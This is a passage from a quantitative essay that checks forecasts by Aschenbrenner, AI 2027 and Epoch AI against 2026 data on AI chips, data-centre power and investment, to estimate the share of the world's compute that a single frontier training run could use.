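Aschenbrenner counts the cost of having the machines for years because he thinks nobody can rent one of the largest clusters for a single run. He calculates the cost for GPT-4 in two ways, and both give $500 million. The first prices its older A100 chips by the hour. The second takes 10,000 H100-equivalents at $25,000 each and doubles the total to cover the power supply, the building, cooling, networking and maintenance staff.

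That cost is less informative about the training run, because the developer also uses the machines for experiments, failed runs and other models. Aschenbrenner adds that a lab might both train and run a superintelligence on the trillion-dollar cluster. The 12.5 to 21 percent is therefore the share of a year's spending or chips that one lab could gather in one cluster. The flagship run would use all of that share only while nothing else ran on the cluster.

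Dividing by a single year's investment probably overstates the share too. If a lab spread the cluster's cost over 2029 and 2030, when his doubling rule gives investment of $4 trillion and $8 trillion, the cluster would account for about 8 percent of the two years' total.

Aschenbrenner expected most of the world's other chips to run finished models. He gave the example of Meta, which had only about 45,000 of its planned 350,000 H100s, or 13 percent, in its largest training clusters. He thought Meta had more users to serve than other developers did, but expected inference to take "a strong majority of the GPUs" as everyone's products grew. He said the same when he discussed the cluster table on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024.

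That is hard to reconcile with the 2030 row. If inference takes two-thirds of the year's chips, a cluster with 21 percent of them would hold more than 60 percent of the rest, leaving about 13 percent of the total for all other labs' training and research combined. Yet Aschenbrenner also thought that several companies might have giant clusters. A 12.5 percent share fits better, since a second lab could have a cluster of the same size with some chips left over. Chips from earlier years would ease the shortage, although many of those would also be serving users. I suspect he extended the two trends separately and never checked whether the 2030 figures were consistent with each other.

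### From four orders of magnitude to 2e29 FLOP

Aschenbrenner projects a 2030 cluster four orders of magnitude larger than GPT-4's. He does not convert this into FLOP in the chapter, but GPT-4's training compute was about 2e25 FLOP, and 10,000 times that is about 2e29, the same as Epoch AI's headline figure for 2030. Epoch AI notes that a model of that size would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.

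Aschenbrenner's four orders of magnitude describe the growth of the cluster. Multiplying GPT-4's training compute by the same factor is an added step, which assumes that the 2030 run lasts as long as GPT-4's and uses its chips equally well. At a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second each, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 23 days at full speed to perform 2e25 FLOP, or 77 days at 30 percent utilisation. A hundred million of them would perform 2e29 FLOP in 77 days at the same utilisation.

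Epoch AI's run reaches the same training compute as Aschenbrenner's with only 16 million chips, mainly because it lasts longer and uses 8-bit arithmetic. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, Aschenbrenner's 100 million chips would perform 1.3e30 FLOP. Epoch AI's run would need only about 3 percent of the 485 million chips that Aschenbrenner's table implies for 2030.

He allows that the cluster could be 4.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's if a trillion dollars bought chips more efficiently than he expected. That would be about 6e29 FLOP by the same conversion.

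Growth in training compute of half an order of magnitude a year from August 2022 gives about 6e26 FLOP in July 2025, close to the 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, released that month.

### The 2026 row

Aschenbrenner's table projects $500 billion of worldwide AI investment in 2026. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates about twice that, $1 trillion, including $581 billion in the United States. It counts the large American cloud companies' capex above its 2022 level as AI spending, then adds private companies and firms in other countries. Two cross-checks, one from company profits and one from government and trade data, also came to around $1 trillion. Goldman's economists warn that some assumptions are hard to verify and that they may have counted some leased equipment twice.

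Even a narrow count passes Aschenbrenner's figure. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had spent more than $515 billion on capex by the end of September, though not all of it was for AI. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Aschenbrenner wrote that total AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, so it reached that level about a year early.

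Aschenbrenner was much closer on the largest cluster, which the table puts at 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, the Indiana site Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, follows at 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 was the largest in September, so the record was then just under 1 GW. These figures cover only the computing equipment, while Aschenbrenner's included cooling. Epoch AI would add roughly 20 percent for cooling at New Carlisle and 40 percent at Colossus 2, which puts both sites somewhat above his 1 GW.

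The chip counts match Aschenbrenner's trend even better. Epoch AI found that the largest single site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and projected 1.1 million at Colossus 2 for July 2026. The trend gives 100,000 for 2024, about 300,000 for 2025 and 1 million for 2026.

The largest cluster arrived on schedule, but total investment was double the forecast. If the cluster cost what Situational Awareness projected, its share of that investment is half what the paper's table implied. A $27 billion cluster is about 5 percent of $500 billion and under 3 percent of $1 trillion.

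The largest cluster's share of new chips, unlike its share of capital, is almost exactly what Aschenbrenner projected. Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, growing 2.6-fold a year, implies roughly 30 million new ones in 2026, against about 24 million in his table. A cluster of 1.1 million would be just under 4 percent of them. The chip and capital comparisons differ because the world spent about $33,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026, while his table implies about $21,000. Part of the reason may be that companies in a building boom pay for land and power equipment well before they install the chips. If the largest cluster also cost more than he expected, which seems likely, its capital share fell by less than half.

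I would put more weight on the chip share, because it does not depend on what anyone paid. Even so, 4 percent is probably too high for a single run at one site. Epoch AI notes that a data centre may not be used entirely for one training run, and lists SpaceX's AI division, the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. A run spread over several sites could be larger.

### The rows for 2028 and 2030

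The later rows look harder to reach. The largest site that Epoch AI expects at the start of 2028 is Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, while Aschenbrenner projected 10 million for that year. The largest planned site by power is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 GW compared with his 10 GW. Epoch AI tracks only sites where construction has begun, so its list may be missing some that open late in 2028. Aschenbrenner also noted that spreading a run over many locations would make the power much easier to find.

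Aschenbrenner's power figures were also probably too high for the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months in computing capacity but only every ten months in power, or 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year. He projected 3.2-fold annual growth for both. Hyperion's planned 1.6 GW is about 440 watts per H100-equivalent, before cooling. More efficient chips would let a lab build the 2030 cluster with far less than 100 GW, but they would not change the cluster's share of AI power as long as everyone else had them too.

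*Situational Awareness* projects $2 trillion of AI investment in 2028, which is plausible. Goldman Sachs expects AI spending to rise from 0.9 percent of world output in 2026 to 1.4 percent in 2028, or about $1.7 trillion if world output grows 5 percent a year in dollars. The essay's $8 trillion for 2030 is less plausible. It would be about 6 percent of world output, and Goldman Sachs puts the peak of earlier technology booms at 2 to 5 percent of GDP. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts expecting the largest cloud companies to spend about $1.2 trillion in both 2028 and 2030.

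According to Fitzgerald, free cash flow, the money left over after capex, was already negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Aschenbrenner expected revenue to pay for the expansion, as he thought it had for every previous tenfold increase. He also thought investment above $10 trillion a year could become plausible if AI sped up economic growth. Without such growth, the $8 trillion row is very unlikely.

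With a lower total, the same share would pay for a smaller cluster. If worldwide investment stayed at $1.7 trillion until 2030 and the largest cluster took 12.5 percent of it, that cluster would cost about $210 billion, close to the $200 billion in Epoch AI's footnote and about a fifth of the $1 trillion Aschenbrenner projects.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) is the most detailed published assessment of these forecasts, comparing the essay with events up to 21 May 2026. It finds substantial support for his predictions about computing and energy, but little for his political ones, such as a government takeover of the leading labs. It argues that this is because spending totals and scaling curves follow fairly regular trends and political coalitions do not. It also argues that a careful reader of SemiAnalysis and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of the technical forecasts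 in 2024. The assessment does not examine the share of the world's chips in one cluster, and Aschenbrenner's record on the separate trends behind that share only partly supports his forecast of it. He can be right about both trends for two years, as he more or less has been on chips, and still be wrong about how long one can outgrow the other.

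## AI 2027 and its two-step allocation

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Like Epoch AI in 2024, Dean multiplies a company share by a run share. Epoch AI chose one value of each for 2030, while Dean forecasts both for successive periods from 2024 to the end of 2027 and estimates how the company uses the rest of its chips. His combined share peaks at about 5 percent, compared with Epoch AI's 26 percent and the 12 to 21 percent in Aschenbrenner's tables.

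### From 10 million chips to 100 million

Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. He expects chips of a given size to get 1.35 times faster each year and factories to make 1.65 times as much chip area as the year before.

The second factor depends on advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that connects a processor to its memory, and on production of the fast memory itself. Dean thinks raw capacity for each will double every year, but reduces this by a factor of 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. Silicon wafers are not a constraint before 2028, since AI chips used at most 3 percent of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023. After 2027, Dean expects wafer supply to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year.

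This part of the forecast has held up well. Dean projected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which lies between Epoch AI's later estimates of chips in operation and chips sold. The stock has since grown faster than the 2.2-fold increase Dean projected for 2026.

### Owners and users

Google owned about 21 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2024 by Dean's estimate, but used only about 30 percent of those to develop advanced AI. The rest mostly ran its recommendation systems. That gives Google a company share of 6 percent for AI development, far below Epoch AI's 33 percent, which counted all of Google's chips.

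OpenAI had about 5 percent. Dean estimated from its reported costs that it rented an average of 250,000 H100s during 2024 and was renting 460,000 by December. He then assumed, for illustration, that OpenAI would still be the leader in 2027, and raised its share to 20 percent by the end of that year. The summary of his forecast gives 15 to 20 percent.

The extra chips come from several places. Microsoft builds aggressively for OpenAI, and late in 2026 the leading company starts building its own data centres, spending about $90 billion to acquire 6 percent of the world's compute. The share of world compute used by American companies, excluding the main AI developers and Google's and Meta's other businesses, falls from 23 percent to 11, and the share used by the rest of the world falls from 18 percent to 11. Dean is relatively uncertain about the leader's share, since a lead in AI might compound,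 and says that his leading company could stand for any of the top three.

The leading company's compute grows about 40-fold in three years, because the world's stock grows tenfold and the company's share of it grows fourfold. The stock can keep growing after 2027, but the share has much less room to rise. Another three years of growth at Dean's rate of 1.5-fold a year would take it from 20 percent to 68 percent.

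### Agent-0 to Agent-4

For each of OpenBrain's models, Agent-0 to Agent-4, Dean gives the world's stock of AI compute during training, OpenBrain's share of that stock, and the training run's share of OpenBrain's compute. His table has no column for the run's share of the world stock.

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Company share | Run share | Combined share | Training compute (FLOP) |
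|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 2.4% | 1e27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 3.6% | 4e27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 5.0% | 2e28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar to Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 3.8% | 1e28 more |
| Agent-4 | Aug to Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 3.6% | 1e28 more |

The figure for Agent-2 follows from the other columns. Fourteen percent of 38 million is 5.3 million H100-equivalents, and 36 percent of those is 1.9 million. At 1e15 FLOP per second each, their combined peak is 1.9e21 FLOP per second. Running at full speed from April 2026 to March 2027, about eleven months or 29 million seconds, they would perform 5.5e28 FLOP. The total is 1.7e28 at 30 percent utilisation and 2.2e28 at 40 percent, both of which round to 2e28.

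Dean is inconsistent about utilisation, using 40 percent in a chart of the company's growth and 30 percent in its yearly budget. A note gives 35 percent for pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and 20 percent for post-training, which then refines the model, largely by reinforcement learning. A rate of 30 percent gives totals close to those in every row of the table, while 40 percent would put Agent-1 nearer 5e27 than 4e27. If 60 percent of Agent-2's chips did post-training, as his 2026 split suggests, and ran at 20 percent utilisation, its total would be about 1.4e28.

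All these totals are in 16-bit arithmetic. Dean counts Agent-2 as 4e28 FLOP at 8 bits, which is the number to compare with Epoch AI's 2e29 for 2030.

Before rounding, Agent-2 takes about 12.5 times as much compute as Agent-0. The larger world stock accounts for a factor of 3.8, the higher combined share for 2.1 and the longer run for 1.6. The share therefore contributes less than the growth in chips, even in a forecast that concentrates so much compute in one run. The longer run may be unrealistic, since it lasts eleven months and Epoch AI thought runs of up to nine months worthwhile. Stopping Agent-2 at nine months would cut its total compute by almost a fifth.

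### What the other chips do

The run share comes from a separate table of how the leading company divides its chips. Dean gives values for every year from 2024 and every quarter of 2027, and four of them are enough to show the pattern.

| Use of the company's chips | 2024 | 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
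| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI outputs | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Between 2026 and late 2027, training's share of compute falls by 20 percentage points and the share used to serve customers falls by 15. Experiments gain 29 of those 35 points. In the scenario, AI systems can do most research work by then, so the company has more than enough researchers but too few chips to test their ideas. Dean allocates only 6 percent of compute to running the AI researchers because running more of them would leave even less for experiments. Synthetic data's share peaks early in 2027, when the company has nearly stopped pre-training and relies on post-training.

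The company's training compute still grows in absolute terms, from an average of 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 3 million in the last quarter of 2027, while compute for experiments rises from 240,000 to more than 5 million. In a note, Dean says he expects training compute to stay constant during 2027, partly because the company would not want to copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to more sites, where someone might steal them. But his table shows training compute rising by more than 40 percent between the first quarter of that year and the last.

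The drop from 40 to 20 percent depends on the scenario's assumption that AI research becomes automated. A company that still relied on people for research would have less reason to move so many chips into experiments, and Dean projects that training will "fluctuate around 40%" until the automation begins. Keeping the run's share at 40 percent would double the combined share in late 2027, from 3.6 to 7.2 percent.

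### Where one run ends

It is hard to say what counts as a single run for Agent-3 and Agent-4, because the company does no large pre-training run in 2027. It continues to train the large model from 2026, and Dean writes the compute for these two models as additions to what came before. *AI 2027* treats "finishes training" as a misnomer even for Agent-1, because the company keeps updating its models.

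If Agent-2 counts as the run, it takes 2e28 FLOP over eleven months. If the run continues until the end of Agent-4, it takes 4e28 FLOP over about twenty months. The combined share hardly changes, averaging a little above 4 percent over the twenty months. Because the two definitions differ mainly in duration, using only the share from Dean's table would miss a factor of two in the result.

The share does change if the training run is defined differently. Pre-training gets 40 percent of training compute in 2026, so if only pre-training counts, Agent-2's combined share falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. If the synthetic data counts as part of the run, the share rises to nearly 8 percent. Dean's 5 percent is a reasonable middle figure for a model that gets most of its training after pre-training, but it covers every training job at the company, and he assigns all of them to one model at a time.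 Epoch AI made the same simplification in 2024, but it reduces the accuracy of Dean's estimate less because he has already excluded the experiments and synthetic data.

Dean's example for 2024 accounts for just over half of the 40 percent allocation. He suggests that OpenAI used 100,000 H100s for four months on a pre-training run of about 3e26 FLOP, then an average of 100,000 for two and a half months on reinforcement learning. That is 40 percent of the average fleet during those months, but only about 22 percent of the company's compute for the year, including 13 percent for the pre-training run. The other 18 points of the allocation would have to be training jobs that he does not describe.

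### The same allocation in dollars

Dean also projects that the leading company's yearly compute spending will rise from $40 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2027, while worldwide spending on AI data centres rises from $600 billion to $1 trillion. The company's share of worldwide spending is therefore 6.7 percent in 2026 and 10 percent in 2027. Multiplying these shares by the training percentages puts the company's training at about 2.7 percent of worldwide spending in 2026 and 2.4 percent in 2027.

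These ratios divide the cost of using chips by the cost of buying them, so they understate the capital that a run ties up. Agent-2's 1.9 million H100-equivalents are almost 8 percent of the 25 million that Dean expects manufacturers to produce in 2026. Buying them at the average price would take the same share of that year's spending, about $46 billion. Agent-4's 2.9 million would be 5 percent of production in 2027. In Aschenbrenner's tables, by contrast, the largest cluster's share keeps rising.

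The company's spending is uncertain even within the forecast. Another of Dean's tables puts it at $30 billion in 2026 and $120 billion in 2027, which changes the company's share to 5 and 12 percent. Both company and worldwide spending for 2026 have turned out higher than forecast. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute that year, which is about 5 percent of the roughly $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs estimates for worldwide AI investment.

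### How confident Dean is

Dean calls the forecast's sections on chip production and on who uses the chips "uncertain but informed", but he describes the section on how the company divides its chips as "a best guess not an informed forecast". The combined share comes from multiplying the two kinds of estimate, so it can be no more reliable than the guess.

The training-run table is in a section marked "uncertain but informed", which is easy to misread because the table's run shares come from the guess about usage. Dean's summary more clearly describes the estimates of production and distribution as relatively independent of the scenario, and everything after them as far more dependent on AI advancing as fast as AI 2027 projects.

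### How the forecast has fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events up to early 2026. Both work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. They found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to 75 percent. Compute had mostly kept up with the prediction, except possibly in the size of the largest training run.

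Their best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They stressed that this guess was very uncertain because companies no longer disclose how much compute they use for training. In Dean's table, Agent-1 finishes training in February 2026 with four times the compute of Agent-0. Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI lists, used half as much compute as Agent-0.

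A lack of chips does not easily explain the shortfall. The world stock was close to the forecast, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of it at the end of 2025, compared with the 9 percent Dean assumed for Agent-1. If Lifland and Kokotajlo are right about the largest run, the leading company used a smaller share of its chips to train one model than Dean expected, or used them for a shorter time. The first step of the allocation has held up better than the second, as his labels would suggest.

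Later revisions concern the speed of AI progress more than the allocation of chips. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the actual pace in August at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. They also changed their forecasting model to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly. A company benefits from better training methods only after it has trained a model with them, and including that delay makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

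In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Dean, became much more bullish in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027, and they now expect AI systems to surpass the best human researchers during 2027. If they are right, the condition for moving chips from training to experiments could be met on Dean's original schedule, which would support a run share nearer 20 percent than 40. METR's estimate is rough, though, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

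### After December 2027

Dean's forecast ends in December 2027 and gives no figure for a training run in 2030. Extending it to 2030 requires assumptions about how the world's stock of AI compute, a company's share of that stock, and a single run's share of the company's compute change over the three additional years.

Posting as romeo on the LessWrong forum, Dean breaks training compute down into chip efficiency, chip production, the share of the world's chips used in the run, and the run's duration. Through 2027, the first three grow 1.35-fold, 1.65-fold and 1.5-fold a year, or about 3.4-fold together. He regards the growth in the share as a one-time gain. For 2028 to 2045, in a discussion of what would happen if funding stopped growing, he suggested 1.3-fold annual growth in production and 1.2-fold in efficiency, or about 1.56-fold together. This calculation includes no growth in the share,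 so the share stays constant. Three years at this rate would make the largest run 3.8 times bigger, compared with 39 times at the earlier rate.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 spreadsheet projected that AI data centres worldwide would use 435 GW by 2030, according to the compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in AI (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026). An earlier draft of that forecast reports a revised figure of 300 GW. The published version extends the revised projection to about 370 GW in 2031, with annual growth slowing from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. It predicts shortages in the chip supply chain, mainly of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. As a check, it estimates that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031, and that half of their output from 2026 onwards would be enough for 390 to 430 GW of AI chips.

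Both versions divide the total by region. The published one gives the United States a little under 70 percent in 2031, China 15, Europe 5 and other countries 11. The draft gives the United States 84 percent and China almost all the rest. Neither version estimates what one company or one run would get. Applying Agent-4's combined share to the 300 GW would give a run about 11 GW, but that would add an assumption to these projections.

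*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the group's follow-up scenario, recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Any allocation of chips in it therefore describes what the group wants to happen, so it does not fill the gap with a prediction either.

Converting gigawatts into chips adds another uncertainty. Dean's table puts the power needs of AI data centres at 15 GW at the end of 2025, while *Europe 2031* puts their capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. His chip count for that date was close to Epoch AI's, so the error is mostly in the power per chip. If the same gap persisted until 2030, 300 GW could power about half as many H100-equivalents as his efficiency figures imply.

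## Epoch AI's 2025 report and a trend that needs a rising share

Dean starts from the world's chips and works out how many go into each run. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI instead extends the past growth of training compute to 2030, then checks whether investors, chipmakers and power companies could support a run of that size. The run's share of the world's chips is a result of this calculation. Epoch AI states the share only for 2025, in a footnote estimating that a frontier training run used about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while it was running. Its growth rates imply a share for 2030.

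### A thousandfold increase

Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and expects the largest models of 2030 to use about 1e29 FLOP. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years at full speed to do that much arithmetic.

The main reason to extend the trend is that it has lasted. Extrapolating it in 2020 would have predicted the largest run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy, and it continued unchanged after the arrival of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Epoch AI therefore assumes that growth will continue unless something specific stops it. It examines the supply of data, chips and electricity and finds nothing there that would clearly limit growth before 2030. It is least certain about whether investors will keep paying. AI developers' revenue had been growing about threefold a year, and at that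 rate would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to make spending on this scale believable.

Epoch AI also describes the 2030 run as 1,000 times the size of the leading runs of 2025. Fourfold annual growth produces about that increase in five years, while fivefold growth produces a 3,125-fold increase. But 1e29 is 1,000 times 1e26, and Grok 4, released two months before the report, had used about 5e26. The 2030 run would be 200 times the size of Grok 4's, and a thousandfold increase from Grok 4 would be 5e29. The difference looks like rounding in a forecast that covers many orders of magnitude, but it changes the implied share by a factor of five.

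### From 2.5 percent to 39 percent

Epoch AI projects that the world's installed stock will grow 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as training compute. According to the footnote, runs have room to grow faster than the stock because a run takes only about 2.5 percent of it.

How much of that room the trend would use follows from the identity. If the length of a run, its utilisation and the precision of its arithmetic stay the same, then

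**share in 2030 = share in 2025 × growth in training compute ÷ growth in installed stock**

At 2.3-fold a year, the stock grows 64-fold in five years. A thousandfold increase in training compute is 15.5 times as large, so the share would rise from 2.5 percent to 39 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. Epoch AI does not publish these percentages, which are calculated from the 2.5 percent starting point.

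| Growth in training compute | Stock grows 2.3-fold a year | Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | Stock grows 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year (1,000-fold by 2030) | 39% | 26% | 10% |
| 4.5-fold a year (1,850-fold) | 72% | 47% | 19% |
| 5-fold a year (3,125-fold) | 121% | 80% | 32% |

A share of 121 percent is impossible, so the top of Epoch AI's range for training compute is incompatible with its own growth rate for the stock unless runs get longer or more efficient. Even 39 percent is hard to believe, because Epoch AI thinks at least half of the world's AI compute in 2030 will probably go to inference. A run with 39 percent of the total would then take almost four-fifths of the rest, leaving about a fifth for every other developer's training and research.

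The starting share of 2.5 percent seems sound, although Epoch AI doesn't show how it arrived at the figure. Epoch AI expects a stock of 600 million H100-equivalents by 2030. At its growth rate, that implies 9.3 million in 2025, close to Dean's estimate of 10 million for March of that year. A 2.5 percent share of 9.3 million is about 230,000, slightly more than the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus, then the world's largest cluster. At 40 percent utilisation, 230,000 H100-equivalents would perform 4.9e26 FLOP in two months, almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4.

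### What $200 billion would buy

The investment figures imply a much smaller share. Epoch AI expects the cluster for a leading model in 2030 to cost about $200 billion, because the price of the largest clusters has risen 1.9-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) projects the same cost. It uses data on about 500 AI clusters built from 2019 to 2025 and fits trends to those that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. The computing power of these clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, split evenly between more chips and faster chips. If these trends continue, by June 2030 the leading cluster would have 2 million chips, draw 9 gigawatts and reach 2e22 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

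The cluster would be as fast as 20 million H100s, or about 3 percent of Epoch AI's projected stock. At 40 percent utilisation it would need 145 days to perform 1e29 FLOP and two years to perform 5e29. Its cost works out to $10,000 per H100-equivalent, a rate that can be used to price the other versions of the forecast.

| Run in 2030 | H100-equivalents needed | Share of 600 million | Hardware cost |
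|---|---|---|---|
| 5e29 FLOP in two months | 240 million | 40% | $2.4 trillion |
| 1e29 FLOP in two months | 47 million | 8% | $470 billion |
| 1e29 FLOP in five months | 20 million | 3% | $200 billion |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve the chips, shares and costs in the first two rows and the time in the third, but the rows would still differ. The shares calculated from the "1,000 times" and "$200 billion" figures in *AI in 2030* differ by a factor of about 12. The $200 billion cluster could complete the 1e29 FLOP run in about five months, but a thousandfold increase over Grok 4 on that cluster is not realistic.

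A run could also use more than one cluster. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and Epoch AI expects that practice to spread. In that case, the cost of the largest cluster is a lower limit on the cost of the hardware used for the largest run.

Epoch AI's electricity projections imply another share, 28 percent. Epoch AI expects the largest training run of 2030 to need about 10 gigawatts if past trends hold, and AI as a whole to use 1.2 percent of the world's electricity, or about 36 gigawatts on average. It notes that training runs may come to take up a larger part of AI's energy use. But 36 gigawatts is far too little for the chips in the same forecast. Spread over 600 million H100-equivalents, it is 60 watts each, about a seventh of what Epoch AI's 2024 analysis expected for 2030. The total is also only slightly above the capacity that *Europe 2031* estimates for the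 start of 2026. The share is therefore high more because the estimate of total power is low than because the run is large.

### Longer runs instead of a larger share

Epoch AI points out that the largest clusters grew at about the same rate as the world's total stock of chips, so their share of it has not risen quickly. At the published rates of 2.5-fold a year for the leading cluster and 2.3-fold for the total stock, the leading cluster's share would have risen by about 65 percent in the six years to 2025. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year over the same period, partly because developers trained for longer.

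Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year among 38 frontier language models released since 2020. It estimates that longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A longer run needs fewer chips at once for the same amount of training. If compute grows fivefold a year and runs lengthen 1.4-fold, the number of chips in use needs to grow only 3.6-fold.

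Training time has a limit, however, because a developer that waits can use better chips and methods. Suppose that technology improves at a continuous rate *g*, and that a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date. A run lasting *d* years must start *d* years before that date, so the useful work it does is proportional to

***d* × e^(−*gd*)**

This is largest when *d* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year and that chips' performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year. Together these improve training 4.05-fold a year, so *g* is 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI publishes the same figure, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It assumes that developers can add new chips to a run in progress, so growing budgets give them little reason to delay.

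If AI systems doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement, from threefold to ninefold a year, the same formula would give a shorter limit of less than five months. Continuing the trend would then require more chips at once, in the same years that Dean expects companies to be moving chips out of training.

On the existing trend, runs reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, although Epoch AI's range extends from August 2025 to September 2029. Working back from May 2027, a typical frontier run in September 2025 should have lasted about five months. *AI in 2030*, published that month, cites recent reports that frontier training had stabilised at around two months. Lengthening runs from two months to 8.6 would cut the implied 39 percent share to 9 percent, while starting from five months would cut it to 22 percent. Two months fits better with the size of Grok 4, since 230,000 H100-equivalents running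 at 40 percent utilisation for five months would have performed more than twice its estimated compute.

If two months is right, developers have considerable room to train for longer. They may not want to, though, because each extra month delays the next release, which hurts a lab that competes by releasing new models every few months. The formula leaves out this disadvantage.

### The stock has grown faster than 2.3-fold

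The required share rises faster when the world's stock of computing power grows more slowly, so the 2.3 matters as much as the training trend. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. In a later count that included all the major chip designers, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That period includes 2023, when quarterly sales of AI computing power grew roughly sixfold in a year.

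The newest estimate, the 2.5-fold annual growth that You found in quarterly sales, is lower still. The stock's growth rate follows that of sales with a delay. The stock grew from about 6.7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million in 2025, so sales that year were about 13 million. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they add 33 million and the stock grows 2.7-fold. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock grows 2.6-fold in 2027, and its annual growth then approaches 2.5-fold.

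It is less clear whether sales will keep growing at that rate. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before a new generation of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a finding that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. All of these are estimates of chips delivered, with no subtraction for retired chips, and for most chip types Epoch AI's range covers about a factor of two.

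If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will reach about 870 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029, already above the 600 million in *AI in 2030*. At the 425 watts each that Epoch AI expected in 2024, these chips would need 370 gigawatts, more than the 300 gigawatts in the AI Futures Project's revised forecast for 2030. Sales growth will therefore probably have to slow before then, and 600 million remains a reasonable projection even though the growth rate behind it was too low for 2025 and 2026.

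If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and training compute grows fourfold, the implied share for 2030 is 26 percent, which matches the central value of Epoch AI's 2024 analysis only by coincidence. If training compute grows fivefold, the share doubles every year, from 2.5 percent in mid-2025 to 10 percent in 2027, 20 percent in 2028 and 80 percent in 2030.

A training run that kept to the fivefold trend after Grok 4 would have used about 4e27 FLOP by November 2026. Finishing that run in two months would take about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 4 to 5 percent of the stock. Colossus 2, the largest known site, has 1.5 million according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and several companies share it. A developer could reach 4e27 FLOP by using two sites or training for longer. No company has disclosed such a run, but Epoch AI has had little data on closed frontier models since early 2025, so the trend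 may have held without outsiders being able to confirm it.

### How long the share can keep rising

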